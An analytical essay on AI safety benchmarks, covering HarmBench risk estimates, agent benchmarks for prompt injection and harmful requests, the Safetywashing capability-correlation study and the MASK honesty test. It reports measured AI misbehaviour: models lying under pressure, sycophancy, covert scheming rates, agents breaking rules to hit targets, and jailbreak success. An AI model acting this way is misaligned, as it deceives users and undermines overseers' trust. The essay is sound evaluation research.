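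In a second example, they estimate severity in dollars. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright attacks in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They combine this rate with rough figures for how common jailbreaks are, how often an alleged infringement leads to a lawsuit, and how much courts award. They estimate a liability of about $10,000 a year for a platform with 1,000 daily users, but only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The award they use, $31,591, is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is too low for estimating expected losses because a few awards run into the millions.

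Some safety researchers doubt that this kind of calculation suits AI, because failures come from complicated interactions between people and systems rather than from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers treat such estimates as rough guides and add safety margins. This is a good reply for accidents but less convincing for deliberate misuse, since attackers look for whatever works and past frequencies may not predict what they try next.

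A full risk estimate also differs from a benchmark score because it depends on how many people use each product. Yu and colleagues built a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that gap comes from the number of users, since the estimate attributes 59% of this use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. The estimate would help a regulator decide which product to examine first, but it is a poor guide to which model behaves better.

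### Safety depends on context

Unlike the answer to a sum, the safety of a response can depend on who is asking. A list of lethal drug doses is routine information for a hospital pharmacist but could be fatal for someone in a crisis. Yu and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where it matters who is speaking and to whom. Most of the benchmarks they reviewed use a single question and answer, which leaves little room for this context.

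They also criticise a bias question in which a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model has to say which one has had healthy habits recently. Real medical questions come with a history and other facts. A model could avoid the stereotype in this short question but rely on it when interpreting a patient's notes, or the reverse.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. In a study that Yu and colleagues cite, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. If benchmark makers settle such disagreements by majority vote, the final label reflects the views of whichever group had more raters. They therefore have to decide whose judgement counts, which was unnecessary for GSM8K because its maths problems have definite answers.

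Researchers also dispute capability constructs such as reasoning, but they can usually agree on the correct answer to a reasoning problem even when they disagree about what the problem measures. With many safety tests, they can disagree about both. This difference is smaller for some safety properties, such as whether a model emailed a user's password to an attacker, which is mostly a question of fact.

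Composite safety scores may still be useful. A consumer price index combines things as different as bread and rent, but it is useful because everyone can see what goes into it. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend that makers of safety benchmarks name each harm they test, explain how they measure it and say whose values they used. A composite of this kind can be legitimate on Kane's view of validity if nobody treats it as a measure of one underlying property. Makers should also state the weights, because these can decide which model looks safer, as Claude 3 Opus's two rankings show. HarmBench's single attack success rate hides these choices by pooling very different harms.

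### Benchmarks for agents

Agents are AI systems that act through tools, for example by sending emails or running code, so their failures can do damage directly. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 agent safety benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. The first author decided which risks each benchmark covers, and three language models then flagged possible mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not replace having a second person classify the benchmarks independently.

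They classed 34 of the 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning that the agent works in an isolated environment, often with imitation tools. Only five are more realistic. Four run real tools inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and one uses live websites. In the remaining benchmark, a language model simulates the tools' responses.

Li and colleagues argue that realistic tests reveal more unsafe behaviour. They compare OpenAgentSafety, a containerized benchmark with unsafe rates of 50% to 86% on the relevant tasks, with ToolEmu, which uses simulated responses and has a rate of 23.9%. The claim is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the 23.9% is for the safest agent tested in the ToolEmu paper and the two benchmarks use different tasks.

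A clearer problem is that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure safety without measuring whether the agent can do its job, so an agent that does nothing could get a perfect score. Twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one tests for over-refusal (declining harmless requests). An agent may also look safe because it is incompetent. In WASP, the benchmark with live websites, attackers often diverted agents that then lacked the skill to finish the attack. A more capable agent might have finished it, so the safety score could fall as capability rose.

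Only three of the benchmarks assess latent dispositions, or what a model would tend to do given the opportunity. Dispositions are hard to measure because behaviour can depend on small details. In one of the three, removing one tool cut the rate of scheming (the model covertly pursuing its own goal) from 59% to 3%. It is difficult to say which figure better represents the model's disposition.

Finally, Li and colleagues found no validation of benchmark results against incidents in deployment. A benchmark could still predict such incidents well, but there is not yet any criterion evidence that one does.

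### Do four agent benchmarks rank models alike?

Li and colleagues also ran a test of their own with 12 models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench, an earlier benchmark from Li, Fung and others, tests whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. These are the unsafe rates for four of the models:

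| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

They measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is calculated by ranking the models on each benchmark and adding up each model's ranks. The more the benchmarks agree, the more these totals differ, because the same models keep ranking near the top or bottom. W is the spread of the totals divided by the largest spread possible, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means every model has the same total. Four unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.25 on average.

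For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that using different benchmarks can lead to contradictory findings about safety.

The four benchmarks cover three different risks, so "contradictory" is too strong a word for their results. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at ignoring hidden instructions, and discriminant validity requires some disagreement between tests of different risks. The disagreement is good evidence against treating any one of the benchmarks as a measure of agent safety in general, but it does not show that any of them fails to measure its own construct.

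AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only pair that target the same risk, so comparing them could have tested convergent validity. But 10 of the 11 models scored 0% on InjecAgent and the other scored 2%, which is one failure in 50 cases, so the scores barely distinguish the models. AgentHarm has a similar but milder problem, because 10 of the models scored between 4% and 20% on only 50 tasks, and many of their confidence intervals overlap.

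The AgentDojo results look odd. Every injection in AgentDojo succeeded against three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but none in InjecAgent did. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. However, a fault in the set-up or scoring could have affected every workplace in the same way. Someone would need to read the transcripts to rule that out.

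### Can these reviews be compared with the general one?

These percentages can't be compared directly with the ones from the 445 general benchmarks, because the two reviews used different criteria for items such as uncertainty. Bean and colleagues' 16% covers only papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but they included benchmarks whose makers only added a disclaimer. The share of safety benchmarks that meet the stricter criterion could be higher or lower than 16%.

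The reviews also sampled different benchmarks. Unlike Bean and colleagues, Yu and colleagues included preprints and papers from fairness conferences. They also defined safety broadly enough to include tests of other kinds of AI, such as MEDFAIR, a test of fairness in medical AI. Li and colleagues covered only benchmarks for agents and included work from 2026, when benchmark makers had more criticism to learn from. Some benchmarks probably appear in more than one review.

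The existing reviews show that both safety and capability benchmarks have serious weaknesses, but they cannot show which group has more. A fair comparison would need one team to use the same questionnaire to code both kinds of benchmark from the same years and venues, ideally without knowing which group each paper belonged to.

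## The 2024 test of safety benchmarks against general capability

To find out whether a safety test ranks models in the same order as a mathematics test, somebody has to run the same models on both. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this with dozens of models in *Safetywashing* and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly track general capability.

Safetywashing is the researchers' term for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. A developer might train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise along with its other scores, and announce that the new model is more truthful. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and several had helped build benchmarks that the study tested, including ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. The study found that ETHICS scores correlated strongly with general capability.

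### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues start with a matrix of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which gives every benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This keeps a benchmark from counting for more because its scores are more spread out.

They then apply principal component analysis, a common way of compressing many related columns into a few. It finds the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always produce more variation. This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

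capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*₁ is the model's standardised result on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. Benchmarks whose results correlate most strongly with the others get the largest weights. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which benchmark best measures capability, but they still have to choose which ones to include in the table.

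Where necessary, they rescore the safety benchmark so that higher scores always mean safer models, for example by counting failed attacks instead of successful ones. Finally, they calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores, which they call the capabilities correlation. They report it as a percentage, so 82.2% means a coefficient of 0.822.

Here is the whole calculation for five invented models, with two capability benchmarks (knowledge and maths) and two safety benchmarks (a moral quiz and a test of resistance to jailbreaks):

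| Invented model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Moral quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 78 | 62 | 1.59 | 88 | 55 |
| Q | 69 | 70 | 1.41 | 91 | 40 |
| R | 57 | 54 | 0.00 | 80 | 72 |
| S | 45 | 38 | −1.41 | 66 | 68 |
| T | 51 | 26 | −1.59 | 61 | 60 |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, so model P's 78 becomes 1.5. The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 16, so P's 62 becomes 0.75. When there are only two benchmarks and they correlate positively, the analysis always gives them the same weight, 1/√2 or about 0.71. P's capabilities score is 0.71 × (1.5 + 0.75), or 1.59. The component accounts for 91% of the variance in the two columns, so replacing them with one number loses little information.

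On the moral quiz, the models rank in the order of their capabilities scores, except that P and Q swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On the jailbreak test they add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180/120, or −50%. The knowledge and maths scores would have predicted nearly the whole quiz ranking but not the jailbreak ranking, in which the two most capable models resist the fewest attacks.

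### The models and the yardsticks

Ren and colleagues ran twelve capability benchmarks on 26 chat models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. The benchmarks include the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, the harder of the two, as well as the exam-style knowledge test MMLU, medical questions and several tests of common sense. In separate analyses of the two groups, the first component explained 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models. If scores on the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, no component would explain much more than a twelfth of the variance, except by chance.

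All of these models had openly available weights, because the tests often require the probability a model assigns to each answer, which was hard to get from closed models. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. When the team added GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to a reduced version of the analysis, it scored well above all the others, so the main results leave out the strongest models available in mid-2024.

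The team also correlated safety scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, as a check that does not depend on the choice of benchmarks. Where no published figure existed, they estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). Capabilities scores and compute correlate at 96.5% for base models, so the first component is probably close to what people mean by general capability.

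The paper gives two comparisons to help readers judge whether a correlation is high. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average for chat models. The paper counts any correlation below 40% as low but sets no threshold for a high one.

Comparing safety benchmarks with the 67.5% figure makes them look slightly more like capability benchmarks than they are. That figure comes from comparing single benchmarks with one another, whereas a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a composite of twelve, which contains less noise and so tends to give higher correlations. The appendix to *Safetywashing* allows a fairer comparison because it lists each capability benchmark's correlation with the capabilities score. For chat models, these correlations range from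 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for the medical questions, with an average of 83%. They are a little too high because each benchmark contributes to the score it is compared with. A safety benchmark at 80% therefore correlates with the score about as strongly as an ordinary capability benchmark does, and one at 60% about as strongly as MATH, the least typical of the twelve.

### Results for chat models

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
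|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday scenarios | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation, as graded by another model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
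| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ ambiguous | Not stereotyping people when the facts are unclear | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

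Ren and colleagues give no margins of error. For 26 independent models, the 95% margin would be about zero to above 60% for a correlation of 33%, and roughly 60% to 90% for a correlation of 81%. The real margins are probably wider because so many of the models are related. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact order in the middle is unreliable.

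The "low" label covers two different results. CrowS-Pairs, at 28.5%, has at most a weak relationship with capability, while sycophancy, at −66.8%, has a strong negative one, meaning that more capable models agree more with whatever the user believes. A developer can't improve either score much just by making the model more capable, so neither benchmark is open to safetywashing, but only sycophancy looks like a problem that was getting worse.

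The correlations for base models are usually similar, at 90.5% for QuALITY, 69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for sycophancy. But the correlations for two bias tests change sign. CrowS-Pairs goes from 28.5% for chat models to −31.6% for base models, and BBQ ambiguous goes from −37.3% to 30.8%. Ren's team say the analysis does not change markedly when they switch to base models, which understates the change in these two tests. Neither test appears to have a stable relationship with capability.

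BBQ also has "disambiguated" questions, in which the passage states the answer. They are included to check that a model isn't answering "can't tell" every time. These questions test ordinary reading comprehension, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Desai and colleagues later found, in their 56-benchmark study, that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

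### Knowing what is right and doing it

The team classes ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test as machine ethics benchmarks, but their correlations with general capability range from 82.2% to −66.8%. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider right or wrong. MACHIAVELLI places the model in choose-your-own-adventure stories and records its actions, including how often it seeks power or harms people. The sycophancy test checks whether the model repeats the user's preferred answer.

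Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference is between moral knowledge and behavioural tendency. More capable models know more, including what people consider wrong, but they don't necessarily act on that knowledge. A model could get full marks on ETHICS and still flatter its users, so a high score can't support a claim about how the model behaves.

The distinction is sensible, but it rests on only three benchmarks, and the team warns readers not to use it in place of measurement. TruthfulQA shows why measurement is still needed. Its makers designed its 817 questions to reveal a tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, but its multiple-choice form correlates with capability about as strongly as ETHICS does. Avoiding a falsehood requires knowledge that it is false, so the questions test that knowledge as well as the tendency.

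The result for TruthfulQA also depends on the scoring rule. When chat models write their own answers and a judge marks only whether they are true, the correlation drops to 32.8%. One reason may be that "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model can score well without answering the questions. When answers must also be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%. All three versions use the same questions, so the claim that "TruthfulQA measures capability" is incomplete without the scoring rule.

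Much of the same team later built a test that measures a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to lie, using one set of questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples about checkable facts, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first pressure the model to say something false, for example in a task that involves writing a press statement. They then ask it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it believes. The model is accurate if its belief is true, and honest if it doesn't contradict that belief under pressure. For example, a model that believes the wrong poverty rate and sticks to it under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

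Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 87.3% and with honesty at −59.9%. This is better evidence for the contrast than the earlier comparison of ETHICS with the sycophancy test, because both scores come from the same examples. ETHICS and the sycophancy test differ in many ways, and almost any of those differences could explain the gap between them.

Part of the negative correlation may come from how honesty is scored, however. A model counts as lying only if it has a consistent belief to contradict, and its honesty score is the share of examples on which it does not lie. Smaller models gave consistent answers less often, so fewer of their examples could count as lies. The MASK results still contradict the idea that models automatically become more honest as they get larger, but the scoring makes them weaker evidence that honesty declines with size.

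### Two ways to score calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters for safety because it helps users judge when to check a model's work. Ren and colleagues compared two common calibration measures by correlating each with the models' accuracy on the same questions, rather than with the capabilities score. Lower is better on both measures, so they reversed them before calculating the correlations. For chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

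The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a model gives many answers with confidence *c* and a proportion *p* of them are right. Its squared error is (1 − *c*)² when it is right and *c*² when it is wrong, so the average is:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it measures calibration. The second term, called refinement, does not include confidence and shrinks towards zero as the model gets more answers right. Averaging both terms over every level of confidence gives the Brier score for the whole test. Calibration error is the square root of the first term's average. For multiple-choice questions, the team's Brier score averages the error over all the answer options, but it mixes accuracy and calibration in the same way.

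Three invented models show how much the second term can matter. For simplicity, each gives all its answers with the same confidence:

| Invented model | Confidence | Share correct | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Expert | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The modest model and the expert are both perfectly calibrated, but the expert's Brier score is about five times better. The overconfident model is the only miscalibrated one, yet its Brier score is also much better than the modest model's. Anyone who used the Brier score to pick the better-calibrated of those two would therefore pick the overconfident model.

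The Brier score works well for comparing calibration techniques on one model, because the model's accuracy barely changes and most of the difference in the score comes from calibration. It can mislead when people use it to compare the calibration of different models, because their accuracy can differ too. The formula is the same in both cases, but it is being used to support a different claim, a mistake Cronbach and Meehl would have recognised.

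The contrast between calibration error and the Brier score is a little less sharp in the appendix, which reports results for two other question sets. On these, the correlation between calibration error and accuracy for chat models is 38.6% and 47.9%, and the second figure is above the team's own threshold for a low correlation. After the team rescaled the models' confidence with temperature tuning, a standard correction, the correlation was no higher than 31% on any of the three question sets. The Brier score's correlation stayed above 80% in every version. Calibration error is therefore clearly the better measure for comparing models, but it is not always independent of how much they know.

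### Attacks and dangerous knowledge

Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause failure, and its correlation with general capability differs with the age of the test. ANLI, a reasoning dataset from 2020, was built from examples that fooled the best models of the time. Its scores have an 81.5% correlation with capability. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to questions from GLUE, an older test of language understanding. Its correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original GLUE questions. The added changes no longer had much effect on how models ranked, so for that purpose AdvGLUE was mainly a test of language understanding.

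The figure falls to 45.8% for AdvGLUE++, a later version with stronger attacks. Ren and colleagues write in the main text that neither version meaningfully separates the test from capability, but in the appendix they say AdvGLUE++ does so to a small extent. With 26 models, the 16-point drop could be due to chance.

Jailbreaks gave the opposite result. The team tested three kinds on the harmful requests in HarmBench: human-written prompts, prompts refined by another language model, and strings of text optimised by an algorithm. The capabilities correlations for chat models were −31.4%, −42.8% and −28.4%, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. For base models the correlations were much more negative, at −79.2%, −78.7% and −61.5%. Base models have mostly had no training in refusing requests, so a more capable one may be better at producing what the attacker asked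 for. Refusal training presumably weakens the correlation in chat models.

The team found a similar split in image classifiers, using accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, as the measure of capability. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, have a 97.9% correlation with ImageNet accuracy. Resistance to small, deliberately calculated changes in an image has a correlation of −41.8%. The people who built these tests gave much the same reason for all of them, that real systems will meet hostile or unusual inputs, so nobody could have told from the reasons alone which tests would track capability.

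WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, has some of the strongest correlations with general capability in the study, from −81.1% to −87.5%. They are negative because a model that knows less gets a higher safety score. A valid test of dangerous capabilities should correlate closely with general capability, as WMDP does. The team conclude that it is not prone to safetywashing, because making a model more capable will worsen its score. WMDP is most useful for checking methods that try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact.

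### How "around half" adds up

Ren and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at "around half". One way to reconstruct it is to count the language-model measures in their main results, treating the three parts of WMDP as one measure and the two calibration measures as separate. Ten of the resulting 20 measures have a correlation above 40%. Adding BBQ's disambiguated questions and Winogender, another bias test that they mention as correlating strongly, makes it 12 of 22.

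The proportion depends heavily on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes QuALITY and GPQA, two question-answering tests, because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. It includes MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because some people treat matching human preferences as alignment. All four correlate above 60%, as one would expect from tests that reward good answers. Without them and WMDP, the count falls to 6 of 15. The study also leaves out areas that had no established benchmark, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models. "Around half" fairly describes the benchmarks the team chose, but it isn't an estimate for safety benchmarks in general.

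The team would probably reply that its complaint is precisely that developers and researchers present preference and oversight results as safety work. It calls this a jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two constructs differ because they have different names. The complaint is convincing for MT-Bench. If MT-Bench scores rise with capability about as reliably as scores on a typical capability benchmark, a developer's higher score is no evidence that safety improved beyond what greater capability would bring.

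These correlations come from models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, larger models did worse on it because they had absorbed more misconceptions, as Ren and colleagues note in their MASK paper. By 2024 the trend had reversed. ANLI may likewise have measured something distinct from general capability when its examples still fooled the best models. The sycophancy and jailbreak figures may not hold for the models of 2026, which are far more capable and have had different safety training.

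*Safetywashing* therefore recommends that new safety benchmarks report their capabilities correlation, and that researchers recheck existing benchmarks as training methods change. It also favors scoring that separates safety from general capability by design, as calibration error does, over instructions about proper use. Such instructions have a poor record. For example, early researchers on image corruption used metrics that corrected for general accuracy, but later researchers drifted back to metrics that didn't.

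They also argue that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable. If a benchmark does capture a safety property and its scores rise with capability, future models will probably improve on it anyway. This is good advice, but they go on to call alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from general arguments to research priorities, a counterproductive paradigm. The correlations can't support that claim. They show that such arguments are a poor guide to how a given benchmark will behave, but not whether the arguments are right about future systems.

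The team caution that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models by tossing coins would also have a capabilities correlation near zero. High correlations need careful interpretation too, because a property can improve alongside capability and still be worth measuring.

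## What a correlation with capability does and does not show

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues infer that a safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". A correlation alone can't support this inference. For example, a tape measure still measures height even though height correlates strongly with age among schoolchildren.

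### Other reasons for a high correlation

Greater capability may make a model safer. For example, a model can't knowingly refuse a disguised request for a poison recipe unless it works out what the request is for. A benchmark of such requests could measure safety well and still correlate with capability, because capability is one cause of what it measures. Researchers could check whether capability improves safety by comparing different sizes of one model after identical safety training. If the larger models score higher and also behave more safely in situations unlike the test, capability probably did make them safer. If only their scores improve, the test is probably measuring skill at its own questions.

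Differences between developers could also explain the correlation, as a reader called shash42 suggested in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), the forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues that accompanied the study. More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers had more safety research to draw on. Developers with large budgets can also afford both more computing power and more safety training. If so, capability itself does nothing for safety, and a very capable model whose developer skipped safety training would score poorly on safety.

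Base models have had little or no safety training, but their TruthfulQA scores still correlate with capability at about 0.70. Safety training therefore can't be the main reason for the correlation.

The correlation could also be a method effect from a shared format, such as multiple choice. Changing the format while keeping the content would test this. Keeping the format and changing the content is also informative. HaluEval tests whether models can spot made-up content in three kinds of text. For chat models, the appendix to *Safetywashing* reports a correlation with capability of 0.89 for dialogue, 0.34 for summaries and 0.18 for question answering. The task is much the same in all three, so the format alone can't explain the 0.89.

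The most direct evidence comes from changing a single model. If extra safety training raises the model's safety score without changing its capability scores, the safety score must depend on something besides general capability. A correlation across models can't show this, however high or low it is.

### Small samples and noisy scores

*Safetywashing* treats correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.68. This interval is calculated from the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation, which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), giving 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or 0.01 to 0.83 before converting back. So the benchmark might have almost no relationship with capability, or be as close to capability as two average capability benchmarks are to each other. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about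 270 unrelated models.

The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* come from only eight developers, so they are not independent. If they provided only as much information as 12 independent models, the confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.8.

Noise in the scores creates a different problem, because it makes correlations too low. If each test's errors are independent of everything else, then:

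observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between models that reflects real, repeatable differences. Suppose two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by √(0.8 × 0.6) gives about 0.87, so the underlying traits are nearly the same even though the observed correlation looks moderate. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a safety benchmark measures something separate unless its makers also show that it is reliable. The correction can overshoot if the tests share a format, because their errors are then not independent and some of the 0.60 comes from the format.

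Auditors also want to know whether two safety benchmarks have anything in common besides capability. Say they correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 each with capability. If capability were the only thing they shared, they should correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The partial correlation, which holds capability constant, measures what is left:

(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.22

Controlling for capability removes most of the apparently solid agreement between the two safety tests. The remaining correlation of 0.22 is doubtful, because with 26 models its confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The correction also assumes that the capability score is a perfect measure. If the score's reliability were about 0.82, a full correction would reduce the correlation to about zero.

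One or both tests may still measure safety. If capability makes models more honest, controlling for capability removes some real differences in honesty along with differences in scores that have nothing to do with honesty. Partial correlations can show whether two tests share something beyond capability, but not whether the part of their scores that correlates with capability reflects real safety.

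### Which models are in the sample

A correlation describes a particular set of models as well as a benchmark. The chat models in *Safetywashing* range from Qwen1.5 0.5B, with a capabilities score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, with 4.85. The ten most capable all score between 1.10 and 4.85, and their standard deviation is about 0.41 times that of the full group. When the spread of capability shrinks by a factor *k*, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation *r* becomes:

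*kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²)

A correlation of 0.80 across all 26 models would therefore fall to about 0.48 among the top ten. The second figure matters more for choosing between leading models, because that choice doesn't involve comparing Mixtral 8x22B with a model a few hundred times smaller.

Pooling models from different developers can reverse the sign of the correlation between capability and safety. Suppose one developer's three models score 40, 50 and 60 on capability and 60, 55 and 50 on safety. A richer competitor's models score 70, 80 and 90 on capability and 90, 85 and 80 on safety. Within each developer, more capable models score lower on safety. Across all six models, however, the Spearman correlation is +0.54, because the richer developer's models score higher on both.

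The comment by shash42 gives the example of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge on which more capable models get worse safety scores. If developers start removing such knowledge from their newest models, the correlation will become positive even though the questions haven't changed. The comment also warns that people could make a benchmark's correlation look lower by deliberately picking models with more safety training.

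In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk agreed that the correlations shouldn't be read as showing an intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on the choice of models. The method makes most sense, adamk wrote, within one class of similarly trained models, or even within one family. This is much more cautious than the rule in the paper, and I think it is right, but it leaves too few models for a precise estimate. Qwen1.5, the largest family in the study, has eight chat models, and with eight models an observed correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9.

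### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Another approach is to build a test whose score doesn't depend on a model's knowledge. MASK, the best-known attempt, compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. People wrote the pressure prompts, and the team tried to exclude opinions, obvious fiction and claims of "new evidence" that might change a model's beliefs.

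The evaluator asks the neutral question three times, separately from the pressure prompt. For yes/no facts, the evaluator also asks two indirect questions. A second model, acting as judge, converts each reply into a definite value, such as a poverty rate of 11.4%, or marks it as unclear. A program then compares the values, and the neutral answers count as a belief only if they agree with one another. When the prompt supplies the facts, the evaluator skips the neutral questions.

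Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and matched the automated result in 86.4% of cases. After GPT-4o had replied, they also asked it, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched the MASK labels 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive replies.

The earlier finding that honesty falls as training compute rises looks different when the results are split by developer. The last column here is a new calculation from the published scores:

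| Model | Lies | Openly honest | Neither | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 18.8% | 57.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
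| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |

The lie rate more than triples from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, but the smallest gave no clear answer, or had no consistent belief, in over two thirds of cases. Among clear answers, the lie rate rises only from 49% to 68%, and the Llama 3.1 family shows no steady trend. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 is much larger, at 46 points. How a developer trains a model seems to affect honesty more than the model's size does.

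When the team dropped only the examples where a model has no belief, as its own check, the negative correlation with compute weakened but remained. The correlation disappeared on a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

The main score counts every response except a lie as honest, so Llama 2 7B scores 78.5% even though it was openly honest in only 27.5% of cases. A model that refused every request would score 100%.

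### Lying or playing a part

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether the responses MASK counts as lies are really lies. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance and described its rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise. If so, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

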